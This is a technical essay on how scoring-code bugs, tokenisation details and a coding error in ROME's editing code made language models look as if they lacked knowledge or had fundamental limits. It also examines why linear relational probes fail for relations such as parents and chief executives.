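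To test this explanation, Hugging Face staff cut the saved outputs at the first line break and scored them again. The new scores agreed well with the other benchmarks, but rescoring could not restore digits the models never wrote. In 10% of cases, the expected answer was a decimal, and the output began correctly but stopped at the decimal point. Of the remaining outputs, 40% ended in a number that the code might have cut short. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half the examples, and the full leaderboard update had already taken eight years of GPU time. It is therefore safer to let a model write past its answer, save everything and trim the text later.

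EleutherAI's code followed DROP's official code very closely, so comparing the two implementations would not have exposed the fault in the normaliser. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard until someone wrote a new version of the evaluation.

### What has changed since

Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* now lists the leaderboard as an archived project, but DROP is still in use. Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's collection of evaluations, includes it as *DROP*. EvalScope, an evaluation library, prompts models to write "Answer:" before their answer to a DROP question and checks that answer against several reference answers. EleutherAI's *Releases* records that stop rules still sometimes cut outputs off too early in version 0.4.0 of its code, and that a later version fixed this.

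The leaderboard had a similar problem with mathematics. Its scorer accepted an answer only if the model introduced it with a set phrase. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, ChuckMcSneed asked why one model scored so low in mathematics. Hugging Face's staff replied that the model had not used the phrase, and that the rule followed an established version of the test. On that view, the model had failed to follow the format shown in the prompt.

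Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes a new scorer that recognises answers in many forms. The old one had treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different answers, and "k = 1" as different from "1". Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models, and their scores rose by 4.66 points on average. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually write the answer in boxed notation, which the old scorer could not read.

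Pattern matching remains common. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) relied on it heavily for a benchmark of research tasks in *Act As a Real Researcher* because they wanted reproducible scores, which a language model judge might not give. They acknowledge that pattern matching made the evaluation less robust.

### The same faults in relation tests

A relation usually determines the type of its correct answers. Capitals tend to have short names, birthdays are dates, heights in metres are often decimals, and the answers to "mother of" are people's full names. A scorer that mishandles one of these types therefore marks right answers wrong across a whole relation, just as a bug with long names would, and the result looks like a gap in the model's knowledge. The old mathematics scores, for example, made the models look particularly weak at algebra. The new scorer raised scores most in algebra (8.27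 points) and prealgebra (6.93), and Hugging Face attributes this to the many answers there that are sets or matrices.

Scoring code that cuts each answer at the first full stop can reject correct names of people. If a model answers "John F. Kennedy" when asked for Caroline Kennedy's father, the code saves only "John F". The same rule would shorten "Washington, D.C." but leave most other capitals intact. Cutting at the first line break is usually safer, but if the reply begins with a line break, the code will save an empty answer.

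Missing aliases also affect people more than places. Barack Obama's mother was Stanley Ann Dunham, usually known as Ann Dunham. If the list has only the full name, an exact-match scorer gives "Ann Dunham" zero, while F1 gives it 0.8. Reference works may list a woman under her birth name or a married name, and may spell a foreign name with or without accents. A list with one name per person will therefore probably reject more correct answers about mothers than about capitals.

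Dates have a similar problem. DROP's normaliser would turn "1776-07-04" into 1776.0, 7.0 and 4.0, and "July 4, 1776" into july, 4.0 and 1776.0. Two of the three items match, so the F1 is 0.67 even though both answers give the same date. A scorer should convert both answers into dates before comparing them.

Scoring answers by probability instead of by text can also reject right ones. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains that adding up the log probabilities of an answer's tokens favours short answers. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to each of the four tokens in the right mother's name, and 0.1 to a wrong name that is a single token. The right name's total probability is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, which is just above the wrong name's. With a fifth token at 0.6, the total would fall to about 0.08, and the wrong name would score higher.

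Leading spaces in tokens also affect scoring. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters. Looking up each letter's token with a leading space, instead of the one without, raised accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, by up to 2.5 points with the study's original prompt, and by 3.5 points for one model when the options came before the question. On another benchmark, one model gained more than 11 points. The choice of token also changed which model came first on MMLU. It made no difference when the options were labelled with numbers, because the tokeniser separates the space from the digit. Omitting the space in a relation test could therefore lower scores for relations whose answers are names without affecting those whose answers are years. The drop would probably be larger than in *Mind the Gap*, because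 many relation tests require the right token to rank first among all tokens, not just among a few option letters.

Prompts for chat models also need a *chat template*, the markup that separates the user's turns from the model's. Without it, the model may continue the question instead of answering it. Adding the template may lead the model to reply in a full sentence, which a scorer that accepts only a bare name will reject. Either problem tends to lower the scores on every relation, so it is a less likely cause when only one relation fails.

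#### Separating the answer type from the relation

When a relation has answers of more than one type, comparing scores across the types can distinguish a scoring fault from a gap in knowledge. Suppose a list of heights in metres has 50 whole numbers and 50 decimals. A model that hasn't learned the heights should do badly on both halves, but with DROP's stop rule only the decimals would fail. For "mother of", one could compare names with and without an initial, or people with one known name and people with several.

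A positive control for the scorer replaces the model's outputs with correct answers. Exact copies of the expected answers test very little, because two identical strings stay identical whatever the normaliser does to them. The test answers should look like real outputs, with some inside a sentence, some using an alias, and some running on into the next example. They should also pass through the stop rule. Testing "12.25" followed by two line breaks and "Passage:" would have revealed DROP's decimal problem before any model ran.

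### A scorer that accepts too much

One way to avoid rejecting right answers is to search for the expected word anywhere in the output, but this can credit a model for something it did not do. Santillana (2026), in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, studied two small Spanish-language cybersecurity models, VectraYX-600M and VectraYX-1B. Their training included examples of *tool calls*, in which a model writes a special token followed by a program's name and arguments in a fixed format. A keyword scorer gave the models similar scores for tool use, 0.660 and 0.650, but it could credit a response for mentioning the right tool in ordinary prose.

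Santillana then ran a stricter check that used real training examples with their original instructions and required a well-formed tool call. The 600M model produced one in 6 of 6 cases, each time with a sensible command that differed from the one in the training example. The 1B model produced none in repeated tests of four to six examples. In a larger test on 269 examples, the 600M model produced well-formed calls 93% of the time, and a different saved version of the 1B model did so 10% of the time. The strict check covers only the format, and the 600M model often called tools when it should not have. It made a call 91% of the time when a prompt named something like a shell command but asked a purely conceptual question.

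Santillana also measured the probability of the token that opens a tool call at the start of the model's reply. For the 1B model it was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, so the model was very unlikely to make a call. But the working 600M model would also have failed this check, because it had learned to write a line break before the opening token. Santillana therefore measured the probability again after skipping any whitespace the model wrote. The table gives averages over five examples that needed a tool call.

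| Model | Probability at the very start | Probability after whitespace | Well-formed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| VectraYX-600M | 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.99998 | 5 of 5 |
| VectraYX-1B | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 of 5 |

At the start, the probability was lower for the model that could call tools, by a factor of about four million. A test that measures the next-token probability of "Paris" could go wrong in the same way if the model writes a line break or an opening quotation mark first.

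Santillana had earlier recorded 0 of 8 for a version of the 1B model after a short round of further training, and had counted it as a failed repair. But the test code left out the instructions that accompanied every training example. It also deleted special tokens from the output before looking for them, so even a perfect tool call would have counted as missing. Santillana now treats that version as unmeasured. The same deletion later produced another 0 of 8 for a model that had just passed the strict check 8 times out of 8. Changing one line of code brought the score to 8 of 8. The project had also used a similar false zero to justify changing its training data.

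The keyword scorer behind the second 0 of 8 rejected right answers. Santillana mistakenly presents it as another case of a scorer failing open, which means passing a model that should fail. A third bug did let wrong answers through, in a separate test with 238 new prompts, where the scorer accepted any non-empty argument in a tool call. Correcting it lowered the 600M model's score on part of that test from 0.726 to 0.474. The score of a repaired version of the 1B model fell only from 0.652 to 0.541, which put that model ahead.

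This is one author's work on two small models, and the keyword scores come from a single run. It still shows that neither a strict nor a lenient scorer is reliable on its own. For "mother of", a keyword scorer would wrongly accept "Ann Dunham was his grandmother", and an exact-match scorer would wrongly reject "His mother was Ann Dunham". Running both on the same outputs and reading the cases where their scores differ finds many of the errors quickly.

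### Reading the transcripts

Tests of *agents*, models that carry out tasks by using tools, leave transcripts that may show whether a failed run had the wrong answer or just the wrong format. Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, gave six models 24 tasks involving a small set of files, using three prompts of increasing complexity. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 23 tasks with the shortest prompt but only 14 and 16 with the others. Gemini and Qwen3.5-122B failed 26 times in total with the two longer prompts. Cho's results list 25 of these as format violations and none as wrong answers. Cho concludes that the models understood the tasks but added explanations that broke the required format.

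The labels are weaker evidence than they seem, because an automatic classifier assigned them and nobody checked them by hand. The classifier could label an output "wrong answer" only if it could parse it, so it would also have labeled a wrong answer in the wrong format as a format violation. Gemini's 23 successes with the short prompt are better evidence that it could do the tasks, although Cho ran each combination only once. Reading the 25 outputs would show how many contained a right answer.

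A researcher can sort a random sample of a relation's failures into right answers that the scorer rejected, answers that the code cut off, wrong answers, and replies with no answer. It helps to decide in advance how to treat unclear cases, such as a surname alone. If a sample of 30 failures includes no right answers, the scorer is probably not the main problem. If 10% of all failures were right answers, a sample of that size would have only about a 4% chance of including none.

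Even a close look at transcripts may not identify the cause. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models with several *agent harnesses*, the software that gives a model its context and carries out its actions. They recorded separately whether each run ended normally with a result that could be scored and whether that result was right. On a benchmark of office-style work lasting several simulated days, the model Kimi K2.7 finished all its runs normally with the Codex CLI harness but scored only 12 out of 100. With the OpenCode harness, it finished 88% and scored 70. Crashed runs therefore don't explain the low score, and the model was capable of much better.

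Zhang and colleagues searched the records for replies in which the model's reasoning described an upcoming action but the reply contained neither an action nor any visible text. They found such replies in 6.75% of runs with Codex CLI, 40.5% with Pi CLI (where Kimi also scored 12), and none with OpenCode. Within each of the two low-scoring harnesses, runs with this fault scored less than 1.3 points below the others. Even for Pi CLI, the fault therefore accounts for only about half a point of a 58-point gap, and the cause of most of the gap remains unknown.

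## ROME: a "fundamental limitation" traced to code

Unlike an error in scoring code, an error in editing code can ruin the model itself. Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, changes one fact stored in a language model by altering a single matrix of its parameters. In January 2024, researchers reported that editing certain facts with ROME wrecked the whole model, and they blamed the method. Two months later, two of them and a new co-author traced the damage to an error in the code. The models had worked normally before they were edited, so the failure was not evidence about which facts they stored.

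### How ROME changes a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues developed ROME to test an idea about where models store facts (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). Each layer's MLP has two matrices. The first helps turn the activation at the subject's last token into a vector called the *key*. The second, *W*, turns the key into a *value*, which carries information about the subject to later layers. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) On this view, *W* turns the Space Needle's key into a value favouring "Seattle".

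To make the model answer "Paris" instead, ROME searches for a value *v* that produces "Paris" and then changes *W* so that it maps the Space Needle's key to *v*. A subject's key varies with the words before the subject, so ROME averages the key over 50 short random prefixes to make the edit work in many contexts.

If *a* is this averaged key, ROME adds the following matrix to *W*:

Δ = (*v* − *Wa*)(*C*⁻¹*a*)ᵀ / (*a*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*a*)

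The term *v* − *Wa* is the gap between the desired value and the current one. *C* describes how keys are distributed in a sample of Wikipedia text, and including its inverse reduces interference with other facts. The symbol ᵀ means that a column of numbers is written as a row. The numerator is a column times a row, which gives a matrix of rank one, and the denominator is a single number. The new matrix maps *a* exactly to *v*.

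Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false facts, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The overall score is the harmonic mean of three percentages:

- efficacy, how often the edited model finds the new answer more likely than the old one;
- paraphrase, how often it does so when the prompt is reworded;
- neighbourhood, how often it still prefers the right answer for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

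On GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ROME scored 89.2 and the next-best method scored 66.9.

### Disabling edits

These tests made each edit on a fresh copy of the model. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) instead made up to 1,000 edits in a row on the same copy. At first, nearly every edit succeeded, although the model slowly lost earlier ones. Then, between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit caused the model to lose almost all the earlier edits, fail at ordinary language tasks and stop accepting new edits. Gupta and colleagues called such edits *disabling edits*.

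To test whether accumulated damage explained the collapse, they applied the disabling edits to fresh models. These models also collapsed. On average, a disabling edit moved the weights about 410 times as far as a normal edit, which they describe as a gap of three orders of magnitude. They concluded that disabling edits were "a fundamental limitation of ROME".

The conclusion was reasonable, since the collapse occurred in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and the same facts caused it each time. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a bug, because faulty code usually makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same fact.

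Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, found the same problem by making each CounterFact edit separately. They measured *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, and counted any value above 1,000 as a collapse. Single edits caused collapse in 77 cases for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama 2. The worst edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 68 to about 180,000.

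Only about one CounterFact edit in 285 disabled GPT-2 XL, which is too few to lower an average score much. The usual check for side effects could also miss these edits. After an edit that changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 6,275 but still had a perfect score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged.

### The formula and the code

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, first looked for the cause in ROME's mathematics and found nothing. They then compared the code with the published formula. In two places, the code replaced the averaged key with a different one. This was the plain key, *p*, which comes from the original prompt with no random text in front:

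Δ = (*v* − *Wp*)(*C*⁻¹*a*)ᵀ / (*a*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*p*)

The mismatch is visible in a copy of the code from EasyEdit, a library of editing methods. The file *compute u* averages the key over the random texts, while *compute v* takes the key from the plain prompt and uses it in both the gap and the denominator. For every edit, *compute v* also prints a rescaled version of the denominator, labelled "Division Factor". Comparing this number for a disabling edit and a normal one would have been a quick way to find the problem.

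A two-dimensional example shows how the mismatch can enlarge an update. Suppose *C* is the identity matrix, so it has no effect, and the averaged key is (1, 0) while the plain key is (0.01, 1). The published denominator is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, while the denominator in the code is 1 × 0.01 + 0 × 1 = 0.01. If the gap is the same vector *r* in both formulas, the code's update is 100 times as large.

| Key | Change in its value, published formula | Change in its value, coded formula |
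|---|---|---|
| Averaged key (1, 0) | *r* | 100*r* |
| Plain key (0.01, 1) | 0.01*r* | *r* |
| Another subject's key (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5*r* | 50*r* |

With the formula as coded, the plain prompt gets exactly the intended change, *r*, so the edit counts as a success. But the update acts along the averaged key, and the plain key has only a tiny component in that direction. The update must therefore be enormous to change the plain key's value by *r*, and it does far more damage to other subjects. For most facts the two keys are similar, so mixing them does little harm.

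Measurements on real models fit this account. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2024) found that the denominator in GPT-2 XL averaged 0.04 for edits that disabled the model and 9.60 for normal edits. The numerators differed only by a factor of about two.

A parity test would have missed the error, because EasyEdit's copy shares it with the original code. A better test would multiply the edited matrix by the averaged key and check that the result is *v*, as the published formula guarantees. In the example above, the result would be wrong by 99*r*.

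### Testing the cause by repairing the code

Code often departs harmlessly from a published formula, so finding the mismatch did not prove that it caused the collapse. Gupta and colleagues wrote two versions that each use a single key throughout. Their r-ROME uses the averaged key, as the published formula does, and their p-ROME uses the plain key. If either key were harmful by itself, the version using it should still have made models collapse. Both versions made far smaller updates and prevented the sudden collapse, which is good evidence that mixing the keys was the cause.

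They compared the three versions on GPT-J with the same 5,000 CounterFact facts, first making each edit on a fresh copy of the model and then making all the edits in sequence on a single copy.

| Edits and code | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, original | 99.92 | 96.29 | 75.80 | 89.32 |
| Separate, r-ROME | 99.74 | 99.09 | 80.62 | 92.22 |
| Separate, p-ROME | 99.90 | 97.04 | 80.00 | 91.42 |
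| In sequence, original | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 | 57.53 |
| In sequence, r-ROME | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 | 80.20 |
| In sequence, p-ROME | 99.94 | 94.05 | 52.57 | 75.64 |

With separate edits, the bug lowered the overall score by only about three points. After 5,000 edits in sequence, GPT-J scored 57.53 with the original code and 80.20 with r-ROME. Each of the three percentages comes from choosing between two answers, so choosing at random would score about 50, not much below the original code's result.

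The repair did not prevent gradual degradation. With r-ROME, the neighbourhood score was 80.62 for separate edits but 59.52 for sequential ones, so the edits increasingly spilled over onto similar subjects. Performance on ordinary language tasks also declined after many edits. Gupta and colleagues call this an inherent limitation of ROME that they did not overcome. The faulty code therefore explains the sudden collapse reported in January, but not the gradual forgetting.

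### Which facts caused the collapse

After the repair, it was still unclear why the two keys differed so much for only a few facts. In their June 2024 paper on the causes of collapse, Yang and colleagues found that in nearly all the disabling edits for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt, like "Canada" in the CounterFact prompt "Canada is a part of the". The first token can attend only to itself, and in these models its activations are unlike those of later tokens. The averaged key comes mostly from texts in which "Canada" is not the first token, so it has little in common with the plain key.

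Yang and colleagues tested this by putting random text before the prompts of disabling edits, which made the plain keys look normal. Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3 did not collapse when edited with the facts that made GPT-2 XL and GPT-J collapse, because their tokenisers add a start token, so the subject is never first. When Yang and colleagues removed the start token, those three models collapsed too.

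This probably also explains why Gupta and colleagues found no disabling edits in zsRE, another set of facts. Its prompts are questions such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?", in which the subject rarely comes first.

Some details remain unexplained. Giving the first token the second token's position embedding, the vector that marks a token's place in the text, greatly reduced the damage in GPT-2 XL but did not help GPT-J. The 21 edits that made Llama 2 collapse follow a different pattern, in which the subject ends in a full stop, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr." Using consistent keys prevented those collapses too, but Yang and colleagues did not investigate why these names caused them.

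A researcher who sorted the failures by relation could easily have mistaken this bug for a limitation on certain kinds of knowledge. Editing a country's continent could wreck the model when editing its capital did not, because the template "[s] is located on the continent of" starts with the country and "The capital of [s] is" does not. Relations about people would mostly be safe whether or not the template started with the name, because people's names are longer.

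*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler et al., 2026) checked the pattern on GPT-2 XL with three facts that earlier studies had not used. Editing the model to place China in Antarctica, with "China" at the start of the prompt, raised perplexity 50-fold. Changing the capital of Germany did no damage, and neither did an edit whose prompt began with "Sri Lanka", which is more than one token. The same China edit made with r-ROME gave normal measurements.

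#### A repair that stopped the damage but not the failure

Yang and colleagues also wrote a version of ROME that used the averaged key throughout, the same correction as r-ROME. On the 77 facts whose edits had badly damaged GPT-2 XL, it reduced the highest perplexity from 26,085 to 71, close to the unedited model's 69. But only 5% of those edits, or about 4, took effect.

In the example above, the published formula attaches the new value to the averaged key and changes the plain key's value by only 0.01*r*. The test prompts began with the subject, so they produced the plain key and the model gave its old answer. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the test prompts, all the edits worked, although only 17% also worked on reworded prompts. The repair would have looked complete if they had measured only perplexity.

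These failures barely affect the averages for r-ROME either. At the rate found for GPT-J, a random sample of 5,000 CounterFact facts would include about 19 disabling edits. Even if r-ROME failed on all of them, its efficacy would fall by less than half a percentage point. A researcher checking a repair should therefore report results separately for the cases that used to fail.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

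Later work has supported this explanation. A survey, *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), attributes the collapse to the mixed keys, and Benz and colleagues reproduced both the failure and its repair in their test.

Other studies examined the gradual damage that remained. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) tracked the edited matrix's norm, a measure of the overall size of its numbers, in GPT-2 XL. The norm kept growing over as many as 2,000 edits with ROME and three other methods, while performance on other tasks fell. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) found that MEMIT, a related method that spreads each change over several layers, increased the norm in Llama 3 8B to more than ten times its original value. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) proposes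 an addition to MEMIT that substantially limited this growth over 10,000 edits on GPT-J. Since the norm grows with several methods, a mistake in ROME's code is unlikely to be the general cause.

ROME also has a limitation that fixing the code cannot remove, because its formula relies on one key to represent a subject in every context. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) compared subjects' keys in original and reworded prompts on GPT-J. The cosine similarity between the keys, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. Edits in the higher layers also worked less well on reworded prompts.

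The old bug may still be affecting results. Akshat Gupta, first author on *Rebuilding ROME*, reported it to EasyEdit's maintainers in *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*. The library now includes r-ROME but still offers the original ROME, so a researcher can run the faulty version without realising it. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) ran several editing methods through EasyEdit and found that ROME had lost all its earlier edits by the 25th, on both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. MEMIT did not collapse this way on GPT-J, and Singh attributes the difference to the design of the two methods.

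The mixed keys could have caused the collapse if Singh used the original ROME, but they are not an obvious explanation. If the 25 edits were a random sample from CounterFact, the chance that at least one would disable GPT-2 XL is only about 8%. Repeating the same edits with r-ROME would help settle the question, because if the model still collapsed with the corrected code, there would have to be another cause.

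## A linear probe that fails on parents and chief executives

ROME changes a model's parameters, whereas a *probe* is a small formula used to extract a fact from the model's activations without changing the model. If a probe finds capitals but not chief executives, a researcher may conclude that the model hasn't learned who runs which company. Hernandez and colleagues found this pattern in 2023, but they had tested their probe only on facts that the model recalled correctly.

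### A linear shortcut through the model

Let *s* be the activation at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and *o* the final activation at the end of the prompt, from which the model computes its answer. The layers between them act as a complicated function *F*, with *F*(*s*) = *o*. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether an *affine map*, which multiplies *s* by a matrix and adds a fixed vector, could replace *F* for a single relation. They call such a map a linear relational embedding, or LRE:

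LRE(*s*) = β*Ws* + *b*

The matrix *W* and the vector *b* come from the model's derivatives. For subject *i*, the Jacobian *Jᵢ* is the matrix of rates at which each number in *o* changes as each number in *s* changes. When *s* is close to *sᵢ*, *F*(*s*) is roughly *F*(*sᵢ*) + *Jᵢ*(*s* − *sᵢ*). Hernandez and colleagues computed this approximation for eight subjects and averaged the results, so *W* is the mean of *Jᵢ* and *b* is the mean of *F*(*sᵢ*) − *Jᵢsᵢ*.

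Suppose *s* and *o* were single numbers. If *F*(*s*) = 3*s* + 1, the slope is 3 everywhere and the affine map is exact. If *F*(*s*) = *s*² and the two example subjects are at 2 and −2, the slopes are 4 and −4, which average to 0. The map then returns −4 for every subject, although the right value for both examples is 4. An affine map can therefore fail completely even when the function it approximates always gives the right answer.

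The factor β corrects a bias in the averaged slopes. In four relations that Hernandez and colleagues checked, the model's output changed between 2.5 and 4.3 times as much from one subject to another as *W* predicted. They set β to 2.25 for GPT-J. Averaged over relations, the map's answers matched the model's 59% of the time with this value, compared with 43% when β was 1. When β was 0, the map returned *b* whatever the subject, and its answers still matched 17% of the time.

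### Agreement with the model, not with the truth

*Faithfulness* is the share of subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's. If both wrongly output Sydney as the capital of Australia, that counts as a success.

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 whether sentences were subjective or factual. The model did slightly worse than a rule that always gives the more common answer, but a linear probe reproduced the model's answers with a score of 0.88 out of 1. Such a probe can therefore work even when the model is often wrong, and it can also fail when the model is right.

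Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, define faithfulness differently, as agreement with the correct answer. They applied the derivative method to the same 47 relations, again with eight examples each, and report a mean of 0.41 instead of 0.59. The change in definition probably accounts for much of the difference, so it would be a mistake to read the lower figure as a failed replication.

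### Poor maps for facts the model knows

The 47 relations cover more than 10,000 facts, including word pairs such as adjectives and their opposites. For each relation, Hernandez and colleagues removed the facts that the model got wrong, fitted the map to eight of the others and tested it on the rest. They repeated this 24 times with different sets of eight. Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half the relations. The table shows some of the results for GPT-J.

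| Relation | Facts answered correctly (average) | Different answers in the list | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense of a verb | 61 | 76 | 95% |
| Capital of a country | 16 | 24 | 88% |
| Opposite of an adjective | 64 | 95 | 69% |
| University a person attended | 41 | 69 | 64% |
| Continent of a landmark | 798 | 5 | 56% |
| Headquarters of a company | 316 | 163 | 21% |
| Next form of a Pokémon | 29 | 44 | 15% |
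| Mother of a person | 183 | 962 | 14% |
| Father of a person | 206 | 968 | 7% |
| Chief executive of a company | 90 | 287 | 6% |

The linear map agreed with GPT-J on about 6% of chief executives. Missing knowledge can't explain this, because the test included only companies whose chief executives GPT-J named correctly. Hernandez and colleagues also tried other layers and several simpler linear methods, and none did better. They concluded that the model must find these names by a non-linear process, perhaps because there are too many possible names to encode linearly at a single layer.

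This argument is weaker for parents. The test scored only the first token of each answer, and the 962 mothers' names begin with only 380 different tokens in GPT-J's tokeniser. A model that guessed "Mary" would be marked correct for everyone whose mother was called Mary, so some of the 183 "known" mothers may be lucky guesses. The problem is smaller for chief executives, whose 287 names begin with 208 different tokens.

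A second test suggests that even the poor maps capture something the model uses. Hernandez and colleagues ran each map backwards to calculate how to change one subject's activation so that the model would give another subject's answer. The edit worked for 31% of chief executives, 28% of fathers and 39% of mothers. They chose the layers where these edits worked best, but the rates are several times the faithfulness scores.

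### Predicting the failures without the relation

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same contrast in OLMo-3-7B, a much newer open model. Faithfulness was 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers. They suspected that the difference depended less on the relation than on how readily each subject evokes its answer.

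To test this, the researchers built an *entity lens*. For France, the prompt is "France is known for". They average the model's derivatives over the same prompt for eight other countries and apply the result to France's activation. This ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the activation favours it. The lens uses no question about capitals and no list of answers.

They then looked up where the model's actual answer to each relation's question came in that ranking. The median position was about 7th for capitals, 5,000th for fathers and 32,000th for chief executives. Across 28 relations, the rank correlation between the lens scores and the faithfulness scores was 0.74, where 1 would mean the same order. Adjusting for how common the answers are, or for how many subjects share each answer, made little difference.

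The correlation was lower in the other six models they tried, ranging from 0.43 to 0.69. One of them, Qwen3 8B, initially gave only 0.34. Its activations are unusually large when the subject comes first in the prompt, much like the first-token activations behind most of ROME's disabling edits. Putting a line break before the subject raised the correlation to 0.66. Choosing a prompt after seeing a weak result is risky, but putting "Facts about" before the name instead gave almost the same correlation.

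Rohweder and colleagues also let OLMo write freely about each subject and checked how often the expected answer came up. The text mentioned a city's country 96% of the time, a country's capital 29%, a person's father 11%, and a person's mother 10%.

Unlike the 2023 study, they scored every fact in the list, whether or not the model's answer was right. Some of OLMo's answers about fathers are presumably guesses, which may be harder for a map to reproduce than stored facts. The 7.5% score could therefore partly reflect missing knowledge, which the 2023 filter was meant to rule out.

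#### Twelve capitals out of 22

The 87.5% for capitals overstates how well the map works. It represents 21 matches out of only 24 countries, eight of which were also used to fit the map. The researchers also picked the layer and β that worked best on the same 24.

A separate experiment used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. OLMo named both cities correctly for all 22, but the map for capitals reproduced only 12 of the capitals. It was right for 7 of the 9 countries from the original list and 5 of the 13 new ones, which appear less often in text. Its errors included repeating the country's name, as with Kazakhstan, and giving a famous city connected to the country, such as Paris for Morocco.

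Rohweder and colleagues then split the map into a constant and a part that depends on the subject. The constant for capitals produced no capitals on its own, but combining it with the subject part from the map for *largest cities* again produced 12. The subject part seems to supply general information about the country, while the constant steers the output towards a capital. This fits their view that a map works when the answer is already prominent in the subject's activation.

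### What the first token hides

Both studies compare only first tokens. If the model would answer "University of Michigan" and the map's output would lead to "University of Oxford", the two count as a match because both begin with "University". OLMo gave "University" as its first token for 54 of the 91 people in the relation about universities. A map that returned "University" for everyone would therefore have a faithfulness of 54/91, or 59%, the same as the fitted map. The fitted map's score is therefore no evidence that it distinguishes one person's university from another's.

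Rohweder and colleagues found that 61% of the answers for mothers, 58% for fathers and 45% for universities share a first token with another answer.

Relations whose answers are years produced a more extreme error. OLMo's tokeniser makes the space before a year a separate token, so the model and the map both predicted a space, and faithfulness was 1.000. After the researchers moved the space into the prompt, the two relations scored 0.74 and 0.79. Leaving the error in would have cut the lens's correlation with faithfulness from 0.74 to 0.42, and a reader might have dismissed a real pattern because of two bad data points.

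First-token scoring can also reject right answers. In the test with 22 countries, "Delhi" counted as wrong because the expected answer began with "New". The test also accepted a bare "N" for Palau, because the name of its capital, Ngerulmud, starts with that token.

Shared first tokens can only raise a map's agreement with the model, so they don't explain the low scores for parents. But the test scores only the first token of the answer, so for "mother of" it tests only the mother's first name, or the first piece of it. Many fathers share a surname with their children, and a map might easily recover that surname from the subject's activation, but it comes too late in the answer to count.

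#### Names the model takes for someone else

For Rolf Thommessen, an actor on the list of people, the lens's top token was "whistlebl", which Rohweder and colleagues trace to Thommessen, a law firm known for digital whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which suggest Henry Sobel, a Brazilian rabbi. For the star rho01 Cnc, the lens produced "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also refers to computer-controlled machine tools.

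In a plain test of occupations, the answer "rabbi" for the actor Barry Sobel would look like a gap in the model's knowledge, when the model had really confused him with another Sobel. The effect on faithfulness is harder to predict, since the map only has to match the model's own answer. Rohweder and colleagues give examples but no count, so the share of affected names is unknown. The 2023 filter would have removed many of them, because confusing two people usually leads to a wrong answer.

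An answer about a chief executive may also differ from the list and still be valid for another date, as Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*. A filter based on the list would drop such a fact even though the model has learned it.

### A baseline for each relation

A faithfulness score means little without a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. GPT-J's map for continents scored 56%, which is better than guessing at random among the list's five continents (20%) but worse than always answering "Antarctica". *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) left this relation out because 74% of its answers are Antarctica. GPT-J answered about 798 of the 947 facts correctly. Even if all its errors were about landmarks in Antarctica, "Antarctica"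 would still be the answer to about 69% of the facts it got right.

The constant-answer baseline is usually lower. Lu and colleagues fitted maps for 28 relations in each of four models, using many more than eight facts for most relations. On facts that the models answered correctly, the maps gave the same answer as the model 53% to 56% of the time on average, while always giving the relation's most frequent answer scored about 20%. Christ and colleagues trained maps for 79 relations and got 42% on new subjects, against a baseline of 30%. Their maps did worse than the baseline on 13 of the original 47 relations. A probe can therefore beat the baseline on average and still do worse than a fixed answer on many relations.

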